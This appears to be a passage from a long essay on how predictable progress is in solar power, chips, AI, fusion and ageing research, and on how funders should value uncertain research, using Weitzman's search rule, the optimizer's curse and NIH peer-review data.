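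A computer has many components. If their sudden improvements come in different years, the whole machine improves more smoothly than any one of them, so a forecast for a whole product can be more accurate than a forecast for its parts.

### Fast and cheap feedback

Quick experiments let people make more attempts in the same time, which matters a great deal if each further improvement takes many more attempts than the last. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 20% each time the total number of experiments doubles. Halving the cost then takes about eight times as many experiments in total. A team that has done 100 experiments and does 100 more each year will reach 800 in seven years, but at five a year it would need 140 years.

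Researchers can partly make up for slow experiments by running several at once, as the mouse testing program does. It had tested about 60 compounds by 2025, far more than it could have tested one after another. However, researchers have to choose the next few batches before they know how the current ones turned out.

Fast feedback also exposes bad forecasts. Some AI forecasters found out within about a month that their predictions for 2026 were too low, whereas Homi Bhabha's 1955 forecast of controlled fusion was not proven wrong for 20 years.

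There is less evidence that quick experiments make progress easier to forecast. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to make, and a new manufacturing process takes years to develop, while AI researchers can train a small model in hours. Yet the number of transistors on a chip has been easier to forecast than the skills of AI models. The speed of experiments probably affects how fast a field moves more than how predictable it is.

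### Small units, made many times

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies ranging from small household devices to nuclear power stations. Costs fell faster with experience for technologies with smaller units. Unit size explained about a third of the variation in these learning rates, and the result was similar after the researchers removed the savings from building bigger units.

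They also studied cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to increase with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, and to decrease with size for solar and wind farms. This evidence bears more directly on predictability, because an overrun is an error in the builder's own forecast.

Averaging over many units can explain part of the difference. Suppose the cost of each unit typically differs from its forecast by 30%, and the errors are unrelated. The average cost of 100 units will then typically be off by only 3%, while the cost of a single large unit will still typically be off by 30%. A larger solar farm has more panels to average over, whereas making a reactor larger does not add units. Averaging does not reduce errors from shocks that affect every unit, such as a silicon shortage, so panel prices remain volatile.

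Small size doesn't guarantee rapid adoption. Cars took the longest to spread of the technologies Wilson and colleagues compared, because they required changes to roads and to how people lived. Large units can also improve for a long time. Bigger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. All the technologies Wilson and colleagues compared supply or use energy, so their study is only indirect evidence about medicines or software.

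### How the parts interact

Small technologies also tend to be simpler. In Wilson and colleagues' data, cheaper products had fewer parts, so the effects of size and complexity are hard to separate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which the number of parts hardly matters in the long run, but the connections between them do.

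In the simplest version, each part's cost is a number between 0 and 1. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version of it. This also requires new versions of the *d* − 1 other parts that depend on it, and each new version has a random cost. The inventor keeps the change only if these *d* parts together cost less than before.

Suppose each part costs 0.1, which means it is already better than 90% of the possible versions. If *d* is 1, a random new version has a 10% chance of being an improvement. If *d* is 2, the two new costs have to add up to less than 0.2, which happens only 2% of the time. After many attempts *t*, the model gives

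total cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table assumes that γ is 1.

| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Chance that an attempt succeeds when each part costs 0.1 | Fall in total cost when attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 16% |

With three interacting parts, the model gives about the same rate as many real experience curves, including the one for solar panels. This is only weak support for the model, because nobody can measure γ separately and a different value of γ would fit a different number of parts.

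The model could also explain why some technologies improve erratically. In a real design, some parts are harder to improve than others, and over time the hardest ones make up most of the cost. If several parts are equally hard, people improve them at different times and the total cost falls fairly steadily. If a single part is the hardest, the total cost barely changes for long periods and then drops sharply when somebody improves that part. Two technologies could therefore improve at the same long-run rate, but one could be much harder to forecast over the next five years.

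McNerney and colleagues tested these results with computer simulations, not with the histories of real technologies. Real inventors use what they know instead of searching at random, so they should do better than the model. Basnet and Magee, in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), add that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology. This is a serious omission for a technology like nuclear power, which depended on a discovery in physics and could not have come from improving existing power stations part by part.

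### Progress that money can buy

Forecasting is easier when people know what to spend money on and how much improvement it will bring. An AI developer can use a scaling law to calculate how much a model's loss will fall with more computing power. The forecaster still has to predict how much developers will spend, but not what new ideas they will have.

This works only while someone is willing to pay for it, and the cost can rise. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The trend in transistors looks steady partly because companies kept adding researchers.

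It is hard to tell whether spending causes progress, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Production during the Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered the weapons they needed whatever the price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that François Lafond and others found that production experience accounted for roughly half of the wartime fall in the cost of military products. The other half followed a time trend independent of how much factories had made. So buying more of a product can make it cheaper, but a simple experience curve, which leaves out the time trend, may overstate the effect.

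Fusion is an intermediate case. Physicists can use formulas based on earlier machines to predict how much longer a bigger machine will hold its heat. But each step up in size costs billions of dollars and takes more than a decade, and better physics doesn't guarantee cheap electricity. In ageing research, nobody knows of an input that reliably produces longer lives.

### A measure that stays the same

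Tracking a trend requires a measure that means the same thing from year to year, such as cost per watt for solar panels. By contrast, METR's estimates of AI time horizons changed for the same models when METR replaced its test tasks. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have reliable records of improvement for only about 30 groups of technologies, which cover less than 15% of US patents. Hardly anyone has kept long records of performance for software or clinical medicine.

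A stable measure helps forecasters see progress, but progress can still be uneven. The organisers of the protein-folding contest, for example, scored predictions on the same 0-to-100 scale, yet AlphaFold 2 came as a shock.

### Estimating rates from patents

Singh and colleagues tried to fill the gap with patents. They paired every class in one system for classifying American patents with every class in another, and treated the patents that belonged to both classes in a pair as one technology area. If a patent fell into several areas, they assigned it to the largest. They then kept only the areas with at least about 100 patents, which left 1,757 areas covering 97% of the roughly five million patents they studied from 1976 to 2015.

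They then measured how central each patent was in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the chains of citations that connect other patents. Older patents and patents in some fields collect more citations, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the network. They ranked the results from 0 to 1 among patents granted in the same year.

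Finally, they fitted the average centrality *X* of each of the 30 measured technologies to its known rate of improvement:

yearly rate of improvement ∝ e^(6.2*X*)

An increase of 0.1 in average centrality nearly doubles the estimated rate (e^0.62 ≈ 1.86). The researchers applied the formula to all 1,757 areas.

| Technology area | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Network management software | 229% |
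| Semiconductor devices | 43% |
| Average of all areas | 19% |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13% |
| Pharmaceuticals (largest drug area) | 7% |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 2% |

More than 60% of areas had estimated rates of improvement below 12.5% a year, and the 20 fastest all involved software. Singh and colleagues suggest that software improves quickly because programmers build it from modules that interact little, as the model of interacting parts would predict.

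In an earlier version of the method, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, so it explained about 64% of the variation among the 30 technologies. That is a good fit, but individual estimates could still be far off. The software and drug estimates are the hardest to check because those fields lack long records. A 7% yearly improvement in drugs is also hard to interpret alongside Eroom's law, under which the number of drugs approved per research dollar fell by about 7% a year. Both could be true, since better drugs can cost more to find.

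The number of patents in an area explained only about 2% of the differences in estimated rates of improvement. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that effort within a field matters less than ideas from outside it. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the rates are themselves estimated from patents, and comparing fields can't show how more funding would affect any one of them. The estimates also don't measure volatility, so they can help identify which fields improve quickly but not which ones are predictable.

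### Fields that depend on each other

If ideas from outside a field matter, growth in the fields it draws on should help to predict its own growth. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tested this in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, using US patents in about 650 fields. In their model, new knowledge in a field depends on its own research and on the growth of the fields its patents cite.

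In one example, research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. If the fields are unconnected, their knowledge grows at the same rates. If each draws equally on its own knowledge and the other's, the slower field's rate rises to 2.75% and the faster one's falls to 4.25%.

The researchers tested the model by fitting it to patents from 1947 to 2002 and predicting the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017. They compared it with a standard model that used only each field's own history. Using the network reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points, but it improved the average forecast in only 63% of fields. When the researchers gave the model the actual later growth of the neighbouring fields, the reduction rose to 28 points and forecasts improved in 86% of fields. Forecasters would not have that information, so the 20-point reduction is a better guide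 to how much the network would help in practice.

These forecasts predict the number of patents, which may grow without products getting better. Pichler and colleagues also used a fixed list of fields from the latest classification, so their forecasts could not include the emergence of new fields. A forecaster in 2002 could have used the network to see that a known field was likely to grow, but not to foresee an invention that nobody had classified yet.

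Connections between fields can also make progress harder to forecast. AI developers rely on chips, so steady progress in chips makes their plans more reliable, but a chip shortage or trade ban would disrupt AI as well. Cheaper DNA sequencing helps ageing researchers but has not yet led to a treatment.

### Forecasts that help make themselves true

Forecasts can also change what people do. Making chips requires machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and a new generation of chips can't be made until all of them are ready. In 1992 the American chip industry began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It listed the feature sizes that chips should have in future years and the problems that suppliers had to solve first.

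The roadmap gave all suppliers the same target date. A company that made the next generation of lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon, could expect customers to be ready for them, while a chip maker that fell behind would probably see its competitors move ahead. Companies that believed the forecast therefore had a reason to do the work that would make it true.

The semiconductor roadmap can't explain the whole trend, because Moore's law had already held fairly well for more than 25 years when the roadmap appeared. The 1994 edition projected features of 180 nanometres in 2001 and 130 in 2004, but manufacturers reached them in about 1999 and 2001. They apparently tried to beat the roadmap's dates, so its forecasts encouraged progress but turned out to be too slow.

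Belief in a forecast can help people coordinate work they know how to do, but it can't remove a physical obstacle that nobody knows how to overcome. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap expected processors to run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but those on sale that year mostly ran at 2 to 4 because heat had stalled clock speeds.

Progress is also easier to foresee when a technology earns money along the way. Each generation of chips earned revenue that helped pay for the next, whereas a fusion company can't sell electricity until its reactor works. AI is closer to chips, because companies that expect scaling to continue buy more computing, which helps it continue. But forecasts of dangerous AI can persuade companies or governments to slow down.

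### Five technologies compared

The table scores five technologies on each feature, with 2 for a strong advantage, 1 for a partial one and 0 for little or none. The scores are rough judgements, and the totals give every feature the same weight, although nobody knows how much each one matters.

| Feature | Solar modules | Chips | AI models | Fusion power | Ageing interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
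| Fast and cheap feedback | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, repeatable units | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Few interactions between parts | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress that money can buy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable measure of performance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Forecasting record | Price fairly close to trend, adoption much less so | Transistor counts steady, clock speeds stalled | Loss predictable, skills and dates much less so | Dates missed by decades | Early dated predictions missed |

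Ageing interventions get one point for small units because factories can make pills by the million, but making more pills doesn't show whether they slow ageing. AI models also get one point because developers train only a few very large models, though they can practise on small ones first.

The totals broadly match the record, but several details don't. Chips get no points for interactions because they take hundreds of steps to make, and changing one step often affects others. By that measure alone, they should have improved slowly, but rising research budgets and the shared roadmap may have made up for the difficulty. Chips and AI models also have the same total, yet transistor counts have been easier to forecast than AI skills.

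Solar panels have a perfect score, but the forecast range for their price ten years ahead is still very wide. Fusion scores 2, but the main measure of its physics improved steadily for about three decades before stalling. Milk, which is not in the table, would score badly on several features, because breeding a better cow takes years and a cow's organs interact in ways nobody fully understands. Yet the price of milk is easier to forecast than that of solar panels, because dairy farming changes slowly.

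The comparison also relies on hindsight. People proposed these explanations after seeing solar panels and chips succeed, and anyone scoring the technologies today knows how they turned out. A fairer test would use only documents from, say, 1980 to score many technologies, including ones that later failed, and check whether those with high scores had smaller forecast errors.

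## Is research worth less when its outcome is harder to predict?

Even if a funder could measure how predictable every field is, she would still have to decide whether to prefer the predictable ones. The simplest calculation gives her no reason to, although a project that might produce nothing feels like a worse use of money than one that will certainly produce something.

### When only the average matters

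Suppose that project A costs 1 and will certainly yield benefits worth 10. Project B also costs 1, but it has a 10% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing. Both have an expected net benefit of 9. A funder who pays for a hundred projects like A gets benefits worth 1,000. A hundred unrelated projects like B also yield 1,000 on average, and usually between 700 and 1,300.

This works as long as the tenth success adds as much benefit as the first. That is roughly true for a government that pays for research on many unrelated diseases, because curing one does not make it less useful to cure another. It is not true for a small company that would go bankrupt if B failed, so such a company has good reason to choose A. For a large public or charitable funder with many unrelated projects, predictability matters only indirectly, for instance if the 10% estimate is wrong or if somebody else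 would have done the work anyway.

### When only the best result counts

Now suppose that A and B are two ways of doing the same job, so that people will use only the better one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order in which to try such projects. His method gives each project a reservation price, which is the value of a result already in hand that would make it just pointless to try the project. If a project costs *c* and has a chance *p* of yielding *R*, and otherwise yields nothing, then

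reservation price = *R* − *c*/*p*

This assumes that results arrive without delay. The reservation price is 10 − 1 = 9 for A and 100 − 1/0.1 = 90 for B. The funder should try the project with the highest reservation price, and stop when her best result so far is worth more than the reservation price of every untried project.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 − 1 | 9 |
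| B only | 0.1 × 100 − 1 | 9 |
| A first, then B | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 17 |
| B first, then A if B fails | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) − 1 | 17.1 |

Starting with B is better because it succeeds one time in ten, and then the funder saves the cost of A. If she starts with A, she will go on to B whatever happens, so A's result doesn't help her decide anything. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work on Weitzman's rule, gives the same explanation for a similar example.

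Trying B first instead of second adds only 0.1 here, and nearly all of the gain comes from being able to try both projects. A funder who already has A gains 8.1 by adding B and trying it first. She would gain nothing by adding a second project certain to yield 10, because she would never use it. So when projects compete to do the same job, an unpredictable one can be worth more than a predictable one with the same average.

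Weitzman's example is less obvious. A company can develop an "alpha" process that will save it either 100 or 55, with equal probability, or an "omega" process that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha costs less, takes half as long and has a much higher average saving. Developing only alpha is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for only omega. But if the company can develop both in turn, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. Weitzman concluded that unlikely projects with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

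The order depends on each project's chance of a result good enough to end the search, and bad outcomes hardly affect it. If B yielded 5 instead of nothing when it failed, its reservation price would still be 90, because the funder would use A's 10 instead.

B's advantage over A disappears if the payoffs add. The funder then runs both projects and gets 18 on average in either order, so their predictability doesn't matter. Most research falls between these cases. The benefits of a malaria vaccine and a better battery add up almost completely. Two drugs for the same illness compete, but some patients may respond to only one of them. Competition seems to be common in communications, where rivals overtook many of the technologies that Japan's experts had forecast.

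Weitzman listed several limits to his rule. If the company can afford only one project, it should choose alpha. If a modest, reliable project would provide benefits while the search continues, it may be best to do that project first. The rule also does not always favour long shots. When every approach would yield the same reward, such as a cure for one disease, the funder should start with the one with the highest chance of success per dollar.

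*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) showed that the order can also change if people can use something without testing it. For example, a health service could adopt an existing drug for a new purpose without paying for a trial, at the risk of finding out later that it doesn't work. Most new technologies don't offer this choice, because somebody has to pay to develop them before anyone can use them.

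### Being able to stop early

In Weitzman's model, the funder pays a project's whole cost before she learns anything. In practice she can often pay for a small first stage and stop if the results are bad. Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with more information.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of yielding 800. Its expected yield is 80, so it loses 20 on average and isn't worth funding. But if a pilot study costing 5 of the 100 would show whether the project will work, the funder pays the other 95 only if the pilot succeeds, and the expected profit is 0.1 × (800 − 95) − 5 = 65.5. A pilot would not add value to a project that costs 100 and is certain to yield 80, because the funder already knows that it loses money.

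Real pilot studies are sometimes wrong. If this one also approved a fifth of the projects that would later fail, the value would drop from 65.5 to 48.4, still far better than not funding the project. The cost of early tests matters more. Most drugs fail in Phase I or Phase II, before companies pay for the largest trials. Fusion researchers have no cheap way to find out whether a full-sized reactor will work, so they get much less option value from the uncertainty.

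### The optimiser's curse

All of these calculations assume that the funder knows the probabilities, but in practice she estimates them. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if she chooses the project with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Some estimates are too high by chance, and the highest one is more likely to be one of those.

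The size of the disappointment depends on how much the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) simulates a choice between three options whose estimates are typically wrong by 1. If the options are equally good, the disappointment averages 0.85. If their true values are spaced 1 apart, it averages 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are spaced 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave much lower disappointments for these two spacings, 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation. Disappointment also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good ones, it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

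The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they pick. It does not always lead to a bad choice, because if all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as when a funder compares familiar research with speculative research.

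Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before she studied the project. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Suppose that similar projects have had an average value of 4, with a typical spread of 2.

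| Project | Estimate | Typical error | Weight on the estimate (α) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| Well studied | 8 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 7.8 |

The speculative project looked better by 2, but after the adjustment it is worse by 0.8. A funder who relied on the first estimates would have chosen the wrong project.

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 blog post, simulated a larger version of this. Thirty charitable projects had true effects drawn from the same distribution, but the errors for half of them were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing one of the speculative projects 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Adjusting every estimate did better still.

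This is a serious argument against research with uncertain value, but it assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of other projects. The formula uses the ratio of the two spreads, so if the true effects of speculative projects also varied four times as much, the funder should discount both groups equally. That may well be closer to the truth for research, where most projects yield little and a few yield an enormous amount.

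The curse also comes from errors in the estimate, not from randomness in the outcome. A bet on a fair coin has an uncertain outcome but a known value. Project B is similar if its 10% is a well-measured success rate, like the rate for drugs entering Phase I. If the 10% is one enthusiast's guess about a new theory, the funder should shrink it heavily. Even then, B's place in the order is quite safe when only the best result counts. Its reservation price stays above A's unless its chance of success is below about 1.1%, which would mean the guess was about nine times too high.

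The adjustment is hard to make properly because nobody observes the true values, so nobody knows how widely they vary or how large the errors are. titotal notes that related projects may share errors, in which case a funder who treats the errors as independent will correct too much. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the method only moves the difficulty to the choice of prior. That is true, but taking an estimate at face value also assumes a prior, one in which enormous benefits are as common as small ones. A record of how past projects turned out would give a better prior, which is one reason to study how well funders can predict which projects will succeed.

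Some funders adjust informally for uncertain evidence. GiveWell, which recommends charities, multiplies the benefit found in studies of deworming children by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal approves of the discount but doubts that judging each charity separately fully corrects for the overestimation that comes from choosing those that look best.

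### Problems of unknown difficulty

For some research, even the rough cost is unknown. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* and several related essays, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a way to value work on such problems. He assumes that a problem is solved when total spending on it reaches some amount *D*. People can estimate *D* fairly well for giving every child a laptop, but they may not know it to within a factor of ten for proving a famous conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor.

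Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude has little reason to think that *D* lies between $10 million and $100 million rather than between $100 million and $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives every tenfold range the same probability, between a lowest plausible cost *x* and a highest plausible cost *y*. The chance that somebody has solved the problem by the time spending reaches *z* is then

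chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

Under this formula, called logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success but costs twice as much as the one before. The table assumes that the difficulty lies between $10 million and $100 billion. If earlier spending has failed, the funder can rule out any difficulty below the amount already spent, which raises the chance that the next doubling will work.

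| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next doubling solves it | Average chance per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.10% |
| $1 billion | 15% | 0.015% |
| $10 billion | 30% | 0.003% |

An extra million dollars is about 250 times as likely to solve the problem in the first row as the one in the last. This is the main argument for working on neglected problems, meaning those that have received little money relative to their importance. It applies even if the neglected problem is no easier than the others.

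In Cotton-Barratt's formula for a quick estimate, the benefit per dollar is

*B* × *p* ÷ (*S* × ln(*y*/*z*))

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *S* is what people now spend on the problem each year, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has risen from *z* to *y*. He applied it to fusion, with guesses of $1,000 billion a year for the benefit, $5 billion a year for spending, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times its present total. The answer was $22 of benefit for every dollar.

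If fusion were ten times harder, so that the 50% applied to 1,000 times the present total, the answer would drop only to about $14. If the benefit were ten times smaller, it would drop to about $2. A funder can therefore be very wrong about the difficulty and still get a useful estimate, because the logarithm shrinks the error, but she needs a more accurate figure for the benefit. The $1,000 billion benefit is the least reliable number in the calculation, since cheap solar panels have probably reduced the value of fusion power.

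The logarithm doesn't help if the problem is impossible, because *p* is then zero. The formula fails when people know a solution must be expensive. If every route to fusion power requires a reactor costing $20 billion, the first few million dollars have almost no chance of producing one. Neglect can also be a warning, because the people who know a problem best may have avoided it for good reasons.

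Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty can make a contribution look better or worse. If a problem will take exactly $1 billion to solve, and others will spend $500 million and then stop, an extra $100 million is useless. If the difficulty could instead be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, the same contribution has about a 4% chance of making the difference. But if others will spend $950 million, the extra $100 million is certain to make the difference when the difficulty is known to be $1 billion, and has only about a 2% chance when it is uncertain. So uncertainty strengthens the case for contributing to problems that look out of reach, and weakens it for contributions that seem just enough to finish the job.

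Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields also show roughly logarithmic returns, because researchers tend to solve the problems that need fewer resources first. One of his examples is drug development, where approvals per dollar kept falling (Eroom's law). Rescher saw a similar pattern in science in 1978, with important discoveries arriving at a steady rate while resources multiplied. Analyses of research spending cited in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) also found fairly strong diminishing returns, though this does not show that the returns are exactly logarithmic. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites found that the number of leading researchers grew with the square root of all researchers in new fields, and logarithmically only in mature ones. If progress follows the same pattern, a young field takes longer to use up its good opportunities.

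Failure is also harder to interpret when nobody knows how hard a problem is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether she has failed because her approach is wrong or because the problem is hard. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds within a year 50% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. After one failed year, the chance that the first approach is sound drops from 50% to 41%. If she then spends a year on a second approach and fails again, the chance that the first one is sound rises to 42%, because the second failure suggests that the problem is hard and that she gave up on the first approach too soon.

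In Wu's model, the researcher therefore does best by alternating between new approaches and ones she had abandoned. If she knew the difficulty, she would never return to an abandoned approach. Funders who treat every failure as proof of a bad idea will abandon some good ones, particularly in the least predictable fields. Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who receives only a share of the reward tends to try too few approaches and stay with each for too long, so investors may need to reward early success more generously.

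### Would somebody else have done it?

When estimating a grant's value, a funder should also subtract what would have happened without it. If other people are about to make an advance anyway, paying for it achieves much less than the advance is worth. The grant's additional effect is often smaller for predictable research, because a promising result that everyone can foresee attracts many teams.

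Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone almost simultaneously. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases in 1922, according to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* Generalizing from these cases, the sociologist Robert Merton suggested in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem.

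In 1961, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one person would make them independently, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, when only one person makes a discovery, it is because the others heard the news and stopped. As evidence, he noted that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished and that later scientists made them again. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also pointed to how much scientists worry about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else was close.

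The claim that every discovery would eventually have been made by someone else is hard to test, because a supporter can say that any discovery made only once would have been repeated. Lists of multiples are also a selected sample, like lists of failed predictions, since nobody collects discoveries that were made once. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, avoided this selection problem by searching more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if the papers independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. They found support for Merton's main argument, but a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than his statistical model allowed. However, two papers can displace the same earlier paper without containing the same idea.

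Making a discovery sooner can be worth a great deal, even if somebody else would have made it later. A drug that saves 100,000 lives a year saves 100,000 more if it arrives a year earlier. Cotton-Barratt argues that the main effect of most research on solvable problems is to bring the solution forward. The additional effect is therefore roughly the chance of success, times the yearly benefit, times the number of years gained.

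| Grant | Chance of success | Benefit per year | Years gained | Additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular project that many laboratories are racing to finish | 90% | 100 | 0.5 | 45 |
| An obscure project that nobody else is likely to try soon | 10% | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The obscure project is one-ninth as likely to succeed but has more than twice the additional effect. This result depends heavily on the last guess. If others would have finished the obscure project in four years instead of ten, the popular one would be slightly better. Funders can seldom estimate this time well. Even Wilbur Wright, who knew his subject better than almost anyone, greatly overestimated how long his rivals would need.

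Solving a problem sooner can justify a large research budget. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it at 3% interest and spending it a year later. If there is an even chance of solving the problem before total spending reaches 1,000 times its present level, a single funder should keep spending until the total is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. A solution worth $10 billion a year would justify spending roughly $20 billion in total. He also counts a smaller gain from freeing other funders' money sooner for something else. Whether to start now or wait for better tools is a separate question.

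Unpredictable research doesn't always add much to what others would do anyway. Many companies may pursue the same unlikely breakthrough if the potential reward is big enough, and a dull, predictable project may have no other backer. The metformin trial, for example, has struggled to raise money although its design is ready. Predictability is only a rough guide to how many others would do the work.

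### Ambiguity aversion

Some people dislike unpredictable research because they mind unknown odds more than bad odds, a preference these calculations leave out. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it with two urns, one holding 50 red balls and 50 black ones, the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people would rather draw from the first urn. They also prefer the first urn when black wins. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance of coming out of the second urn. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

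Economists sometimes model ambiguity aversion by assuming that a person judges each option by the worst probability that seems reasonable. Suppose B's chance of success could be anything from 5% to 15%, with 10% as the best guess. An ambiguity-averse funder values B at 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4 and A at 9, so she chooses A, although B is also worth 9 at the best guess.

This caution is partly justified. People often overstate their chances when they have to guess them, as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did with their hundred forecasts, and an enthusiast applying for a grant has an extra reason to do so. A public funder may also have to justify its decisions to people who never agreed to bet on a guess. If the worst case is an irreversible disaster, preparing for it may be wiser than relying on an average.

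A funder who has already shrunk an uncertain estimate towards the prior would count the same doubt twice if she also assumed the worst. Judging by the worst case also ignores how good the best case might be and steers money away from the fields where a little research would teach people the most. The odds that a neglected theory is right stay unknown because nobody pays to test it. Ambiguity aversion would often make no difference when tests are cheap and only the best result counts. Even if B has only a 5% chance of success, its reservation price is 80, so the funder should still try it before A.

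A funder can also reduce ambiguity by funding rival approaches. Someone who bets on both red and black in Ellsberg's second urn is certain to win one of the bets, whatever the mixture. Similarly, a funder who doesn't know which of two rival theories of a disease is right can pay for drugs based on each, and their relative odds will matter much less. This fails if both theories are wrong, which is a real possibility in a field as unsettled as ageing research.

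## Can funders tell in advance which research will succeed?

A funder who wants to rank projects by expected value needs to estimate each one's chance of success. Most public funders come closest to this through peer review, in which other scientists score the applications. Reviewers seldom call their scores forecasts, but researchers can check them against what the grants produced.

### Peer review as a forecast

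The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each application to a panel of scientists. It converts the panel's average score into a percentile rank, where 0 is best, and normally funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, counting the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers and the related patents. They compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and university. Without that adjustment, panels could seem good at judging proposals when they were only favouring people who were already successful. The table shows how outcomes differed for grants with scores about 10 percentile points worse.

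| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Papers | 7% fewer |
| Citations | 15% fewer |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 19% fewer |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1% | 22% fewer |
| Patents | 14% fewer |

The scores predicted the rare, very influential papers better than ordinary ones. This is evidence against the complaint that panels prefer safe projects, although it covers only applications that the NIH funded.

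Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

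The two results are compatible because Li and Agha describe averages and Fang and colleagues describe individual grants. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so grants scored 5 received about 96 more citations on average than grants scored 15. But individual grants typically differed from the citation count their score predicted by about 600. Choosing the better-scored of two grants would therefore pick the more-cited one hardly more often than tossing a coin. With a thousand grants scored 5 and a thousand scored 15, the better-scored thousand would almost certainly receive more citations.

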